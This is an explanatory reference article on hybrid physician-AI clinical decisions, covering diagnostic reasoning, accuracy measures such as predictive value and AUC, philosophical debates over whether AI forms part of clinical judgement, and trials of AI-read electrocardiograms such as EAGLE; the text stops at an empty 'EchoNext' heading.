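# Hybrid physician-AI decisions: whether AI is part of clinical judgement, and who answers for the result

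## What clinical judgement involves and how AI enters it

Clinical judgement is the reasoning by which a physician goes from the known facts about a patient to a diagnosis or a plan, and can justify it. Physicians have long done this reasoning alone or with colleagues, while instruments such as the stethoscope and the X-ray machine gave them material to reason about. Many now do it together with artificial intelligence (AI): programs that have learned patterns from large collections of scans, heart tracings, records or text, and that can mark a shadow on a scan, estimate a risk, draft a note or suggest a diagnosis. A clinical decision to which both a physician and an AI system contribute content is a hybrid decision. (Shared decision-making is something else: there the physician and the patient settle on a plan together.)

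There is disagreement about what the AI contributes to such a decision. On the instrumental view, the system is a tool that supplies information, and the judgement remains wholly the physician's. The rival view is that some systems help form the judgement itself, because they settle part of what counts as evidence. This disagreement matters in practice because a rule that physicians must review the AI's advice assumes they have an independent basis for assessing it, and holding them answerable in court for a decision assumes it was really theirs to make.

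### One patient, step by step

A hypothetical patient, a woman of 68, has been short of breath on the stairs for three weeks. She used to smoke, she takes tablets for high blood pressure, and her ankles are a little swollen. As she gets up to leave, she mentions that she flew home from Australia a month ago.

Her physician begins by gathering facts from the conversation, the physical examination and the first tests. *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015), a report by a US expert committee of the National Academies, describes diagnosis as a cycle: the clinician gathers information, interprets it, forms a working diagnosis, and repeats these steps until the explanation is good enough. AI can enter this cycle before the physician starts thinking about the case. The patient may have answered a program's questions in the waiting room, or a program may have summarized twenty years of records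 on one page. Another may be listening to the visit and writing the note.

Which of those facts matter depends on the diagnosis the physician is considering. The ankles matter if the physician suspects heart trouble, and the flight matters if the concern is a clot in the lungs, since hours of sitting still make clots more likely. Experience helps less than one might hope because patients' symptoms do not always match the textbook. The committee noted that pneumonia in older people often appears as lethargy or confusion, without fever or cough. An AI can draw attention to a fact, by flagging an abnormal blood value, but it can also obscure one. If the automatic note leaves out a flight mentioned at the door, people who read the note later will not learn of it.

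The physician then forms hypotheses. For this woman, a reasonable list (called the differential diagnosis) would include heart failure, in which the heart cannot pump enough blood for the body's needs and fluid builds up, as well as chronic lung disease from smoking, a clot in the lungs, and anaemia. Human working memory limits the length of such lists. Greengrass (2026), in *Transforming clinical reasoning*, puts its capacity at four or five items at a time and argues that AI could keep track of far more explanations. A language model, a program that generates text from patterns in very large amounts of writing, can list fifteen candidates within seconds of being given the case, though the additional ones may not help.

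To test a hypothesis, the physician works out what else should be true if it were correct. If the patient has heart failure, an X-ray may show an enlarged heart, and an ultrasound scan should show it pumping or filling badly. AI often reads the test results at this stage. It might measure the heart on the X-ray, or report from an electrocardiogram (a tracing of the heart's electrical activity) that the heart is probably pumping weakly, even though the tracing looks normal to the physician.

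Physicians can act before they are certain of a diagnosis. According to the National Academies committee, whether to start treatment depends on how sure the diagnosis is, the harms and benefits of treating, and the harms and benefits of finding out more, including the harm from delay. The physician might start a drug that clears excess fluid today and book the ultrasound for next week. If the patient then breathes more easily, that is some evidence for heart failure, though the committee warned that improvement under treatment does not prove the diagnosis right. Missing a clot in the lungs can kill the patient, so even a modest suspicion is enough to justify a test. An AI can influence these decisions by proposing a complete plan or, less visibly, through the level of risk at which an alert appears.

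Last, the physician has to be able to justify the decision to the patient, to a colleague, and perhaps years later to a court. Van Baalen, Boon and Verhoef (2021), in *From clinical decision support to clinical reasoning support systems*, describe clinicians as combining different kinds of information into a coherent "picture of the patient", from which they draw conclusions that they can explain and are responsible for. *Epistemic and ethical limits of large language models in evidence-based medicine* goes further and treats judgement as reasoning that is valid only if the chain of inference holds and it is clear whose inference it is. AI makes it easier to appear to meet this demanding standard, because a language model can write fluent reasons for a decision that the physician reached in some other way or barely considered.

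### Systems that describe, propose, write and decide

Clinical AI can usefully be sorted by its output. Some systems describe images, for example by measuring the heart on an X-ray or highlighting a region of the retina. Others suggest a diagnosis, estimate a risk or recommend a treatment. A large and growing group writes visit notes, discharge instructions and summaries of old records. A few make decisions without review. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, cites an AI that screens people with diabetes for retinal damage and gives its result without a specialist reading the images.

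Describing and proposing overlap, since highlighting a region suggests that something there deserves attention, and writing a summary means choosing what to leave out. Still, members of the public respond to the difference. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026) asked 489 people in Germany to imagine themselves as patients in four eye consultations. Those who read that the AI had suggested a preliminary diagnosis to the physician gave the medical decisions an average trust rating of 5.00 on a seven-point scale, against 5.37 among those who read that it had only highlighted features in the images. In a second experiment, with 570 people, that gap appeared when the physician looked at the images and the AI's output together, but not when the physician had assessed the images first. The visits were imagined, and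 willingness to follow the advice did not differ significantly, so the result is more about how people see the process than about what they would do.

It is hard to say how much physicians use each kind of AI. In the American Medical Association (AMA)'s *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), conducted in January and February 2026, 72% of 1,342 US physicians picked at least one AI use from a list of 17. *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally* (O'Reilly, 2026) gives the better-known figure of 81%, which includes the 9% who were unsure what their practice offered. Among uses that concern a particular patient, writing tasks were the most common: 30% of physicians used AI to create discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes, 28% to document visits or billing, and 28% to summarise charts. Only 17% used it for help with diagnosis, up from 12% in 2024. The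 AMA published no separate figure for systems that only describe or for those that decide without review.

The most common use, at 39%, was summarising medical research and standards of care. The questions physicians type suggest that this use is often tied to decisions about patients. Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*, a news report from October 2026, describes a study of how 950,000 US physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners used OpenEvidence, an AI service that answers clinical questions. Of their queries, 51.9% related to clinical decisions, particularly treatment and management, while diagnosis accounted for 13.9%. Clinicians often asked about fields outside their own specialty, where they are least able to spot a bad answer. The service grew from 355 monthly users in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. The AMA's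 figures are probably out of date. In *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows*, Vaidya (2026) reported in November on a newer survey, which found that physicians' use of AI had risen sharply over the year and that many used it to make clinical decisions.

### What makes a decision hybrid

When a thermometer shows 38.9 degrees, the physician still has to work out what the fever means, so the decision that follows is only tool-supported. Many AI systems also interpret the data. Sánchez distinguishes laboratory analysers and monitors, which supply data for the clinician to interpret, from current AI systems, which supply interpretations, suggestions and risk estimates that go straight into the clinician's deliberation. *Artificial intelligence in health care* makes the same point about AI Clinician, a system that recommends treatment every four hours, including doses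 of drugs that raise blood pressure. The physician in charge takes the final decision, but the system interprets the data, which is an important part of the thinking.

This distinction is useful, but it does not neatly separate AI from everything older. A program that only measures the width of the heart is close to a thermometer, and physicians accepted other people's interpretations long before AI, whenever they acted on a radiologist's report. *A social‐technological epistemology of clinical decision‐making as mediated by imaging* describes hospital teams that build a shared picture of the patient by adjusting and reinterpreting evidence between specialties until it fits together. A radiologist can take part in that process, give reasons for an interpretation, and lose their licence, whereas an AI that supplies an interpretation has no licence and often cannot give reasons that a physician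 could test.

A decision is hybrid when the AI contributes a claim about the patient, or a selection of the facts about her, that becomes part of the grounds for the decision. An appointment system does not do that. Calling a decision hybrid does not imply that the work is divided well. Van Baalen, Boon and Verhoef, in *How Artificial Intelligence can support the practice of doctors*, use "hybrid intelligence" for an arrangement in which human and machine have clearly separate tasks and the clinician stays in the lead. In their scheme, the machine finds patterns in large amounts of data, and the clinician interprets them and fits them to the patient. A system that proposes a diagnosis departs from this attractive ideal, because it has already done some of the interpreting that they reserve for the clinician.

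A further claim is that an AI can be epistemically constitutive of a judgement ("epistemic" means having to do with knowledge). This means that the AI's contribution helps make the judgement what it is, or helps justify it, rather than merely causing it. A reminder to look at the ankles is merely a cause, because once the physician has looked, the swelling is the evidence. But if the only ground for suspecting a weak heart is the AI's reading of a normal-looking tracing, that reading remains part of the justification. The phrase has no agreed definition, and the three questions below, which recur for every case, are this reference's own working questions, not an established test.

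The removal question is whether the physician could have reached and justified the conclusion without the AI. A lucky guess would not count. For the breathless woman with swollen ankles, the answer is probably yes, because the history, the examination and an ultrasound scan would lead to a diagnosis of heart failure anyway. For a patient with no symptoms and a tracing that looks normal, it may well be no. A physician who assesses the images before seeing the AI's output has a judgement to compare with it, while one who sees both together may never know what they would have concluded without it.

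An AI system is opaque when its user cannot follow its path from input to output. Opacity is less damaging when the physician can test the output against evidence that does not come from the AI, and has time to do so. An ultrasound scan, for example, can confirm or refute a claim that the heart is pumping weakly, even if nobody can say how the program reached it. Greengrass notes that opacity has given many deep learning systems a reputation as "black boxes", and that developers are working on explanations. Physicians who can check an output may still not do so. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other available evidence contradicts it, and Sánchez cites a trial in which wrong advice from a model misled even physicians trained in the use of AI.

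AI frames a clinical judgement when it determines which facts, categories or thresholds enter it. If an AI-drafted note omits a patient's flight from Australia, the physician who reads it the next week may reason flawlessly about the heart and lungs and never think of a blood clot. Risk scores can also frame a judgement. In *How decontextualised risk information affects clinicians’ understanding of risk and uncertainty*, British general practitioners discussed risk information such as NEWS2, a score that hospitals and practices calculate from pulse, breathing and other vital signs. One worried that a documented score of five would count against the physician if the patient later turned out to have sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, although the patient's risk was the same with or without the number on file. NEWS2 is simple arithmetic, so framing is not unique to AI, but AI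 adds a selection of information that the physician may have no way to see.

### What the accuracy figures mean

Claims about clinical AI usually include a few standard measures, such as sensitivity, the share of people with a disease who test positive, and specificity, the share of people without it who test negative. Sánchez reports a trial of 900 participants in which the autonomous eye-screening system had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%.

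A physician most wants to know how likely a flagged patient is to be ill. This is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who have the disease. The negative predictive value is the share of cleared people who do not have it. Both depend on how common the disease is, as well as on sensitivity and specificity. The table applies the eye system's sensitivity and specificity to two invented groups of 1,000 people.

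| | Disease in 20% | Disease in 2% |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 200 | 20 |
| Correctly flagged | 174 | 17 |
| Missed | 26 | 3 |
| Falsely flagged | 74 | 91 |
| Correctly cleared | 726 | 889 |
| Positive predictive value | 70% | 16% |
| Negative predictive value | 97% | 99.7% |

The same system, with the same accuracy, is right about seven in ten of the people it flags in the first group and about one in six in the second. Physicians get this wrong with ordinary tests too. The National Academies committee cited cases in which a false positive HIV screening result in a low-risk patient was mistaken for a real infection.

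Many systems produce a score rather than a yes or no, so someone has to choose the score that triggers an alarm. A lower threshold catches more patients who have the disease but also raises more false alarms. The area under the curve (AUC) summarises performance across all possible thresholds. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. A perfect system has an AUC of 1, and tossing a coin gives 0.5. Sánchez reports that one sepsis model already used in hospitals reached only 0.63 when outside researchers tested it. Even when the AUC is high, someone still has to choose the threshold, and if the manufacturer has done so, AI is at least to some extent part of clinical judgement.

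All these figures describe the system by itself. A physician working with an accurate system may do better than either alone, or may accept its mistakes, and only a study of the two together can show which.

The standard of care is the level of care the law requires of a physician, and falling below it is a breach of duty. As AI becomes more accurate, it becomes less clear whether that standard includes using it. Accountability means having to explain and answer for a decision, and is broader than liability, the legal duty to compensate for harm. Sánchez writes that an identified, licensed clinician is accountable for an unaided decision, while accountability for a decision made with algorithmic support is spread across developers, the institutions that deploy the system and the people who use it. Suppose the woman did have a clot, and the physician missed it because the program left the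 flight out of the note. The physician can explain how she reasoned from what she read, but she may be unable to explain why the program omitted the flight.

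## Arguments for and against counting the AI as part of the judgement

The claim that an AI is epistemically constitutive of a judgement has a strong and a weaker sense, which need different arguments. In the strong sense, the program's processing is part of the thinking, just as what happens in the physician's head is. In the weaker sense, the physician may do all the thinking, but the program's output is one of the grounds for the conclusion, or the program has settled which facts could serve as grounds. Similarly, jurors take part in reaching a verdict and witnesses do not, but without a witness there may be no grounds for a conviction, and a judge who excludes a document changes the evidence the jury can use.

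The weaker sense can look too easy to satisfy, since even a thermometer reading is one of the grounds for treating a fever. The interesting cases are those where the program supplies a step of the reasoning that the physician cannot take unaided, such as inferring from a normal-looking heart tracing that the heart is probably pumping weakly. The justification depends more on such steps in some cases than in others, so the weaker sense is a matter of degree.

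### The instrumental view

Spelled out, the argument for treating the AI as a tool runs roughly like this:

1. A clinical judgement belongs to the person who puts the information about the patient together, can explain the conclusion and is responsible for it.
2. In a hybrid decision the physician does all this, and the AI cannot.
3. Therefore the judgement is wholly the physician's, and the AI only supplies information for it.

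Van Baalen and colleagues, who describe the clinician as building a "picture of the patient", give the fullest support for the first two premises. They point out that a decision-support system cannot work a patient's clinical and personal circumstances into its conclusion, and cannot be held responsible as a doctor can. The clinician also has to fit the treatment to what the local hospital can offer, and can discuss the case with colleagues. Van Baalen and Boon had already argued in *An epistemological shift* (2015) that evidence-based medicine, with its randomised trials and rules, does not always help doctors meet their responsibility to decide as well as they can. A program presumably cannot take over that responsibility any more than a guideline can.

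Sokol, Fackler and Vogt (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making*, compare AI with older equipment. Doctors use laboratory results and MRI scans without understanding the chemistry or physics behind them. They can do so safely because manufacturers, regulators and the staff who calibrate and run the machines take responsibility for ensuring that they work properly. So a system can still be a tool even if doctors don't understand how it works.

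The argument fits the breathless woman well as long as the AI's part is small. Suppose a program measures her heart on the X-ray and finds it enlarged. Her physician considers that alongside her swollen ankles, blood pressure and years of smoking, and can explain to her why heart failure now looks likely. If the program instead outputs "heart failure: start a diuretic" (a drug that clears excess fluid), the physician may agree, sign the prescription and give good textbook reasons for it. The physician is still responsible, but it is no longer clear that they put the information together.

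Sokol and colleagues call "decision support" a misnomer for tools that present ready-made conclusions, because such conclusions compete with the doctor's own judgement and curtail it. They prefer systems that lay out several options with the advantages and drawbacks of each, or that help a doctor revise an opinion as results come in. Their view of AI as an instrument is therefore a goal for designers, and they say most existing systems fall short of it.

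Van Baalen and Boon's later work with Verhoef is conditional too. They define decision-support systems as taking over "epistemic tasks", meaning tasks that contribute to knowledge about the patient and that clinicians usually do themselves. This is already more than supplying information. To keep the clinician in charge, they require the system to indicate which factors led to its advice, so that the clinician can judge whether those factors are medically plausible and apply to this patient. The requirement is sensible, but some evidence suggests that meeting it may not be enough. *When the Algorithm Speaks First* (Hanhart and Zohar, 2026) describes a randomised study in which clinicians worked on written cases with a deliberately biased model. Their accuracy fell by 11.3 percentage points from their own baseline. Some of them also saw image explanations that visibly pointed to irrelevant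 features, but these recovered none of the loss. Two thirds of the participants had not known that a model could be biased in this way.

A physician's responsibility for a judgement also does not show that the physician produced all of it. A newspaper editor answers for an article that a reporter wrote, and the reporter's work is still part of the article. The instrumental view holds only if the physician does the integrating, which depends on the system and on how the physician works with it.

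### Relying on sources one cannot inspect

A general practitioner who acts on a pathologist's report has not looked down the microscope and might not recognise the abnormal cells. According to Hanhart and Zohar, the philosopher John Hardwig showed in 1985 that such epistemic dependence, relying for one's knowledge on a source whose reasons one cannot fully inspect, is the ordinary condition of knowledge and no defect in it. Applied to AI, the idea gives an argument for the weaker sense of "constitutive":

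1. A physician can be justified in a conclusion that rests partly on a source whose reasons the physician cannot fully inspect, if there are good grounds for relying on that source.
2. When that happens, what the source reported is part of the justification.
3. There can be good grounds for relying on an AI.
4. Therefore an AI's output can be part of what justifies a clinical judgement.

This does not support the strong sense. The pathologist's report helps justify the general practitioner's diagnosis, but nobody concludes that the pathologist's thinking took place in the general practitioner's mind.

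In the breathless woman's case, the argument applies to only some parts of the decision. Her symptoms already justified an ultrasound scan next week. If a program reads her normal-looking tracing and reports that her heart is probably pumping weakly, and the physician therefore moves the scan to this afternoon, the report is the only reason for the urgency. The physician didn't need the AI to suspect heart failure, but did need it to justify the earlier scan. Asking the removal question about the decision as a whole would miss this difference.

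The third premise is the disputed one. As Hanhart and Zohar present them, the education researchers Bearman and Ajjawi see no special problem with AI here, because human expertise is about as untraceable as an algorithm's output. On their view, trying to see inside the black box is misconceived, and students should learn to work with opacity. There is good evidence for the claim about human expertise. Sokol and colleagues describe neonatal intensive care nurses who correctly recognised which infants were developing life-threatening infections before they knew the blood results, but could not explain how. A physician would have been right to act on such a nurse's worry, even though that meant relying on a black box.

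Hanhart and Zohar accept that colleagues are opaque but think that an algorithm differs from a colleague in ways that matter for diagnosis. A radiologist who cannot say why a nodule looks malignant can still be asked about it, argued with and held responsible. They read Hardwig as justifying dependence on an expert by the expert's character and membership of a community that penalises incompetence, and an algorithm has neither. If the breathless woman's physician telephones a cardiologist about the tracing and mentions the flight, the cardiologist can look at the tracing again with a clot in mind. The tracing program cannot take the flight into account unless somebody built it to. The nurses' case also fits this point, because researchers could go through individual incidents with them and work out which cues they had relied on. Some of those cues were the opposite of the signs that matter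 in adults, and the researchers turned the results into a training programme.

The claim that an algorithm cannot be questioned applies better to programs that read scans and tracings than to language models, which can respond to follow-up questions. A physician could tell a language model about the flight and get a revised list of diagnoses, which weakens this part of the reply. Still, a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its answer.

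Hanhart and Zohar also argue that human and algorithmic errors follow different patterns. A radiologist's mistakes come from that person's fatigue and blind spots and are mostly unrelated from one patient to the next. A model's mistakes tend to fall on whole groups of patients whom its training data underrepresented, in every hospital that runs it. If the tracing program had learned mainly from men and read older women's hearts badly, it would be likely to misread this woman at any hospital that used it, and a second opinion from one of those hospitals would not help. Hanhart and Zohar cite the finding by Obermeyer and colleagues of racial bias in an algorithm that governed the care of millions of people. Their other example, the Epic Sepsis Model, fits less well. It missed 67% of patients with sepsis when outside researchers tested it, but that figure shows poor performance overall and does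 not by itself show that the errors fell on particular groups. The difference between human and algorithmic error is real but one of degree, because physicians also share blind spots. Those who learned pneumonia from the same textbook description will tend to miss it in the same confused, feverless older patients.

Finally, Hanhart and Zohar argue that the evidence for an algorithm concerns a population, while the physician owes a decision to one person. Pooled studies of AI screening for diabetic eye disease give an AUC of about 0.96, but in their view this entails nothing about whether the program has classified a particular patient correctly. That is strictly true, but it is equally true of a blood test, and medicine could not function if evidence about a group never justified relying on a result for one of its members. When the physician knows of nothing that sets a patient apart from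 the people in the trial, the trial is the best guide to how likely the result is to be right. Hanhart and Zohar are more convincing when they say that clinicians should be able, among other things, to state which population a system was validated on and whether their patient belongs to it.

Together, these differences change the third premise of the dependence argument but do not defeat the argument. Relying on an AI has to be justified by testing, knowledge of where the system fails, and evidence about the individual patient, because the grounds for relying on a colleague do not apply.

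### Trust and reliance

Hanhart and Zohar think the common advice that physicians should learn to "trust AI appropriately" confuses trust with reliance. People can rely on anything that works regularly, such as a bridge. Trust, on this account, needs someone who can make commitments and answer for breaking them, so a colleague who lets someone down may have betrayed them, while a bridge that collapses has only failed. The philosopher Hatherley therefore concludes that people can rely on a medical AI but can never trust it. Sokol and colleagues likewise consider trust ill-suited to technology and would judge AI by its reliability and robustness.

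A less demanding notion of trust does apply to machines. Hanhart and Zohar take it from Ferrario and colleagues, for whom trusting a medical AI means relying on it while monitoring less closely whatever makes it reliable. If trust means this, a course that teaches physicians to trust an AI's output teaches them to check it less, which is the opposite of what its organisers want. Hanhart and Zohar concede that people who recommend "calibrated trust" may simply mean what they themselves call calibrated reliance, in which case the disagreement is about terminology. But they think the distinction still matters because physicians can slip from one attitude into the other without noticing, which is how they describe automation bias.

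They propose trusting the people and institutions behind the system and relying on its output only as far as the evidence for this patient allows. The developer, the regulator, the hospital that bought the program and the staff who monitor it have all made commitments and can answer for them. But in the breathless woman's case, the physician may have every reason to trust the company and the regulator without knowing whether the trial included women of her age, or whether the hospital's recording machine resembles the ones the developers used. The physician cannot learn this from a high confidence score either. Hanhart and Zohar note that a model can report a probability of 0.94 and be systematically wrong for a subgroup, a type of device or a range of image quality that its training did not cover.

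On this account, checking the program is a practical matter. With an ultrasound machine down the corridor, the physician can rely on the tracing program provisionally and check its result by the evening. If there is no scanner for a hundred kilometres, the physician has to decide how far to rely on the program using whatever else is known about the patient.

### The extended mind

The strong sense of "constitutive" needs an argument that thinking can take place partly outside the head. The best-known one is in *The Extended Mind* (1998), by the philosophers Clark and Chalmers. One of their examples is the computer game Tetris, in which players must fit falling shapes into gaps. Rotating a shape 90 degrees on the screen takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to choose the button, while rotating it in the imagination takes about 1,000. Players press the button partly to find out whether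 the shape will fit. Clark and Chalmers suggest that if a brain implant did the same rotation, everyone would call it part of the player's thinking, and they see no reason to treat the button differently merely because it is outside the skull.

Clark and Chalmers extend the argument from processes to beliefs with an invented character, Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he learns in a notebook he always carries. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York, he looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Inga, who has a healthy memory, recalls the address and does the same. The notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so Clark and Chalmers count its contents among his beliefs.

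Not every useful object qualifies. Clowes, Smart and Heersmink (2024), in *The Ethics of the Extended Mind*, summarise the conditions: the person typically turns to the resource, can get at it easily, and accepts what it provides without critical scrutiny. Applied to medicine, the argument is:

1. If something outside the head does work that would count as thinking if it happened inside the head, and the person uses it in the way just described, it is part of that person's thinking.
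2. Some clinical AI does such work, and some physicians use it in that way.
3. Therefore some clinical AI is part of those physicians' thinking.

The first two conditions are fairly easy to meet. A program built into the tracing machine is available for every patient and produces its report automatically. The hospital could cancel the subscription, but Clark and Chalmers do not require a perfect connection, since the brain is also out of action at times, such as during sleep. The condition about scrutiny is harder to meet, because a physician must accept the report automatically rather than compare it with the tracing, the symptoms and an ultrasound scan. The program therefore comes closest to being part of the physician's mind when the physician is using it worst. Accepting a source without scrutiny is harmless enough for Otto, who wrote the entries in his notebook himself after learning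 the facts, but nothing the tracing program learned ever passed through the physician's mind.

*AI-Extended Moral Agency?* (Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a taxi driver who always uses a navigation app and does not question its directions as long as things seem to be going well. She gets around the city very competently, but could hardly find her way without the app. The paper treats such an app as a dependent part of a larger whole made up of driver and app. This is probably the nearest everyday parallel to a physician working with AI, and some physicians may come to rely on it in the same way to read heart tracings. An eye-screening system that issues its result without a physician would not count as part of such a whole, because it works on its own and does not extend anyone's thinking.

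Adams and Aizawa, in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, reject the whole approach. They open with a joke in which someone asks why the pencil thought that 2 + 2 = 4, and the answer is that it was coupled to the mathematician. They argue that close interaction with a thinker does not make an object part of the thinking. An alternative view, embedded cognition, is consistent with everything Clark and Chalmers observed about Tetris and notebooks. On this view, outside objects have a large causal influence on thinking, but the thinking takes place in the head. A drop in performance when the object is removed does not decide between the two views, because removing an important cause would have the same effect. For the same reason, a "no" to the removal question does not establish the strong sense. Clark replies in *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind* (2006) that the objection does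 not undermine the argument for the extended mind, and the dispute continues.

The pencil joke is unfair to clinical AI in one respect. A pencil does nothing that resembles thinking, whereas a program that identifies weak hearts from tracings does something that would count as skilled recognition if a cardiologist did it. But this resemblance makes it harder to treat the program's work as the physician's own, because a cardiologist's thinking does not belong to the general practitioner who consults them. Even if the program thinks, only its interaction with the physician could make that thinking the physician's, and Adams and Aizawa object to exactly this step.

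The strong sense may not relieve physicians of blame, since Clowes and colleagues think that making an AI part of a person's mind tends to make that person more responsible for its output. Telakivi and colleagues add that whether a tool is part of someone's thinking is separate from whether it is part of the person who acts, which depends on matters such as control and manipulation. On present arguments, the strong sense is at best unproven for clinical AI and looks wrong for a physician who checks the output, though the arguments about dependence do not rely on it.

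### Framing what counts as evidence

The dependence argument starts from an output that the physician can see and weigh, but an AI can also affect a judgement by determining what there is to weigh. In *AI, Decisions, and the Reasons to Believe*, Babushkina calls AI a "cognition technology", one whose direct aim is to simulate and replace elements of human thinking. It enters a person's decision before the person acts. Building on earlier joint work on hybrid decisions, Babushkina holds that nobody can say how people ought to use an AI's output without first understanding how the system produces it and how it relates to knowledge.

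Babushkina gives the example of a family choosing a pet. They cannot see the animal and have only a program's percentage for how far it is a dog rather than a wolf. The program has an excellent record, but the family does not know that it learned to go by the background, because every wolf in its training pictures stood in snow. The percentage is their only reason for deciding, and whether it is a good reason depends on facts about the program that they do not know.

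The medical version can be set out as follows:

1. Whether a clinical judgement is justified depends on the facts available to the physician and the possibilities under consideration.
2. An AI sometimes determines which facts and possibilities those are.
3. In such cases the AI helps determine whether, and on what grounds, the judgement is justified.

Suppose a program reads the breathless woman's X-ray and gives 85% for heart failure, 10% for chronic lung disease and 5% for pneumonia. Its developers trained it to choose among those three labels, which expert readers had attached to earlier images. The percentages add up to 100, so a clot in the lungs gets no probability, and a physician cannot tell from them that it was left out. A physician who takes 85% to be the chance that she has heart failure has accepted a list of possibilities that someone else chose for another purpose. The number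 also depends on how closely her image resembles the training images under each label, which differs from how often patients like her turn out to have the disease.

One objection is that an influence of this kind is only a cause of the judgement. The weather and the previous patient also affect what a physician notices, and nobody counts those as part of the judgement. The objection is right about many cases, such as the reminder to look at the woman's ankles. It is less convincing when the physician sees only what the AI selected, as with the note that left out her flight. A colleague who reads that note may conclude that heart failure is the best explanation on the available evidence, which is whatever the program kept. The colleague cannot weigh the flight, but its omission makes the conclusion look well supported. This is a reason to treat framing as constitutive in the weaker sense,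 at least where the physician cannot recover what is missing.

It also shows why the removal question is not enough. Without the AI's note, the colleague could have asked the woman about recent travel and reached a better-supported conclusion. The AI was therefore unnecessary, but it still determined what the judgement was based on.

People also frame judgements. A triage nurse decides which complaint to write down first, and a referral letter that says "known asthmatic" can steer a specialist for months. One difference from an algorithm is that the specialist can telephone the author of the letter. Another, which Hanhart and Zohar point out, is that physicians generally consult a colleague when they are in doubt, whereas an algorithm offers its conclusion on every case, often before the physician has formed a view. The British general practitioners in *How decontextualised risk information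 affects clinicians’ understanding of risk and uncertainty* recognised that a risk score can disturb their thinking because it adds an apparently objective fact at a point in the consultation when they do not want one.

Babushkina concludes that a person who decides with an AI has a duty to evaluate its output as a reason, by asking what it is based on and whether it is a good ground for acting. The duty makes sense for a percentage on a screen, but it is harder to carry out when the AI has left something out, because there is no output to examine. The breathless woman's physician can get round this by retaking part of the history and asking about travel. That works only if the physician suspects that something may be missing and has the patient there to ask.

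## Electrocardiograms: signs of heart disease that only the AI detects

An electrocardiogram (ECG) takes a few minutes and costs little, and hospitals record one for many patients who came in about something else. Physicians use it to look for abnormal rhythms, blocked arteries and past heart attacks. They normally need an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan that takes longer and costs more, to find out how strongly the heart pumps or whether its valves leak. In Physics World's *Deep-learning model outperforms cardiologists in identifying hidden heart disease* (2025), Pierre Elias, a cardiologist who develops AI for ECGs, says he learned in medical school that an ECG cannot reveal heart failure or valve disease. AI programs now detect signs of both in tracings that look normal to cardiologists.

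### Learning from pairs of tests

Developers train such a program on the records of patients who had both an ECG and a heart ultrasound, using the ultrasound result as the correct answer. For weak pumping, that answer is the ejection fraction, the share of the blood in the heart's main chamber that leaves with each beat. In a healthy heart, it is more than half. The program is a neural network, a large set of adjustable numbers, or weights, that turn an input into a score. Its input is the ECG, a series of voltages recorded from twelve angles, which it processes in short segments.

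Training begins with arbitrary weights, so the first scores are useless. After each batch of patients, the training software compares the scores with the ultrasound results and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Over tens of thousands of patients, this produces scores that are usually high for weak hearts and low for strong ones. The developers then choose the score above which the program raises a flag, and test it on patients whose records were not used in training. Researchers at the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, trained a network this way on 44,959 patients, counting an ejection fraction of 35% or less as weak. In 52,870 other patients, it had a sensitivity of 86.3% and a specificity of 85.7%.

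Nobody tells the network what to look for. According to *Artificial intelligence in valvular heart disease*, a narrowed or leaking valve puts the heart under extra pressure or fills it with extra blood, which over time changes the size of its chambers and the way electrical signals travel through it. This roughly explains why an ECG can contain signs of valve disease, but not which feature of a particular tracing produced the flag. The physician cannot follow the network's calculation or see the sign it detects. *Artificial intelligence-enhanced electrocardiography in cardiovascular disease management* (Siontis, Noseworthy and colleagues, 2021) describes the patterns as "largely unrecognizable to human interpreters", and Elias, who has read more than 10,000 ECGs, says he cannot see in them what the model detects.

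### The EAGLE trial and its successors

Accurate flags help only if physicians act on them and find patients they would otherwise have missed. *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiograms for identification of patients with low ejection fraction* (Yao and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial called EAGLE that tested this with Mayo's network. The researchers randomly assigned 120 primary care teams at 45 clinics and hospitals to receive the network's results or to work as usual. During routine care, 22,641 adults without known heart failure had an ECG, and the network classed 6% of them as likely to have a low ejection fraction, which the trial defined as 50% or less.

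In the AI group, a positive result triggered an email suggesting that the clinician consider an ultrasound scan. *Provider Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction* reports that clinicians who neither ordered a scan nor gave a reason for declining received further emails.

| | Usual care | AI results available |
|---|---|---|
| New diagnosis of low ejection fraction within 90 days, all patients | 1.6% | 2.1% |
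| The same, among patients the network flagged | 14.5% | 19.5% |
| Ultrasound scan, all patients | 18.2% | 19.2% |
| Ultrasound scan, among patients the network flagged | 38.1% | 49.6% |

In Mayo Clinic's *Trial demonstrates early AI-guided detection of heart disease in routine practice*, Yao puts the gain at five extra diagnoses for every 1,000 patients screened. The gain could have been larger, since half of the flagged patients in the AI group did not get a scan despite the reminders.

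A later trial, reported by Tsai, Lin and colleagues (2025) in *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms*, randomised 13,631 hospital inpatients in Taiwan. Among those at high risk, the AI alerts raised the share who saw a cardiologist from 23.5% to 29.3%. Ahmed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Electrocardiogram Screening for Detection of Low Ejection Fraction*, pooled both trials with a smaller one from Nigeria and found 36% more diagnoses with AI, or one extra for every 204 people screened. The paper rates the certainty of this result as high in its text but low in its table. The lower rating is easier to defend, partly because everyone in the AI group of the Nigerian trial had an ultrasound scan at the start, which would find extra cases with or without AI.

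The total number of scans in EAGLE hardly rose because the network flagged so few people. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the small rise reflects AI making physicians more selective about scans, but the percentages in the table imply that about 17% of patients without a flag had a scan in each group. An extra diagnosis does not necessarily help a patient live longer or feel better. *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for assessment of left ventricular systolic dysfunction*, a review from August 2026, notes that neither EAGLE nor the Taiwanese trial was designed to show such benefits.

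### EchoNext

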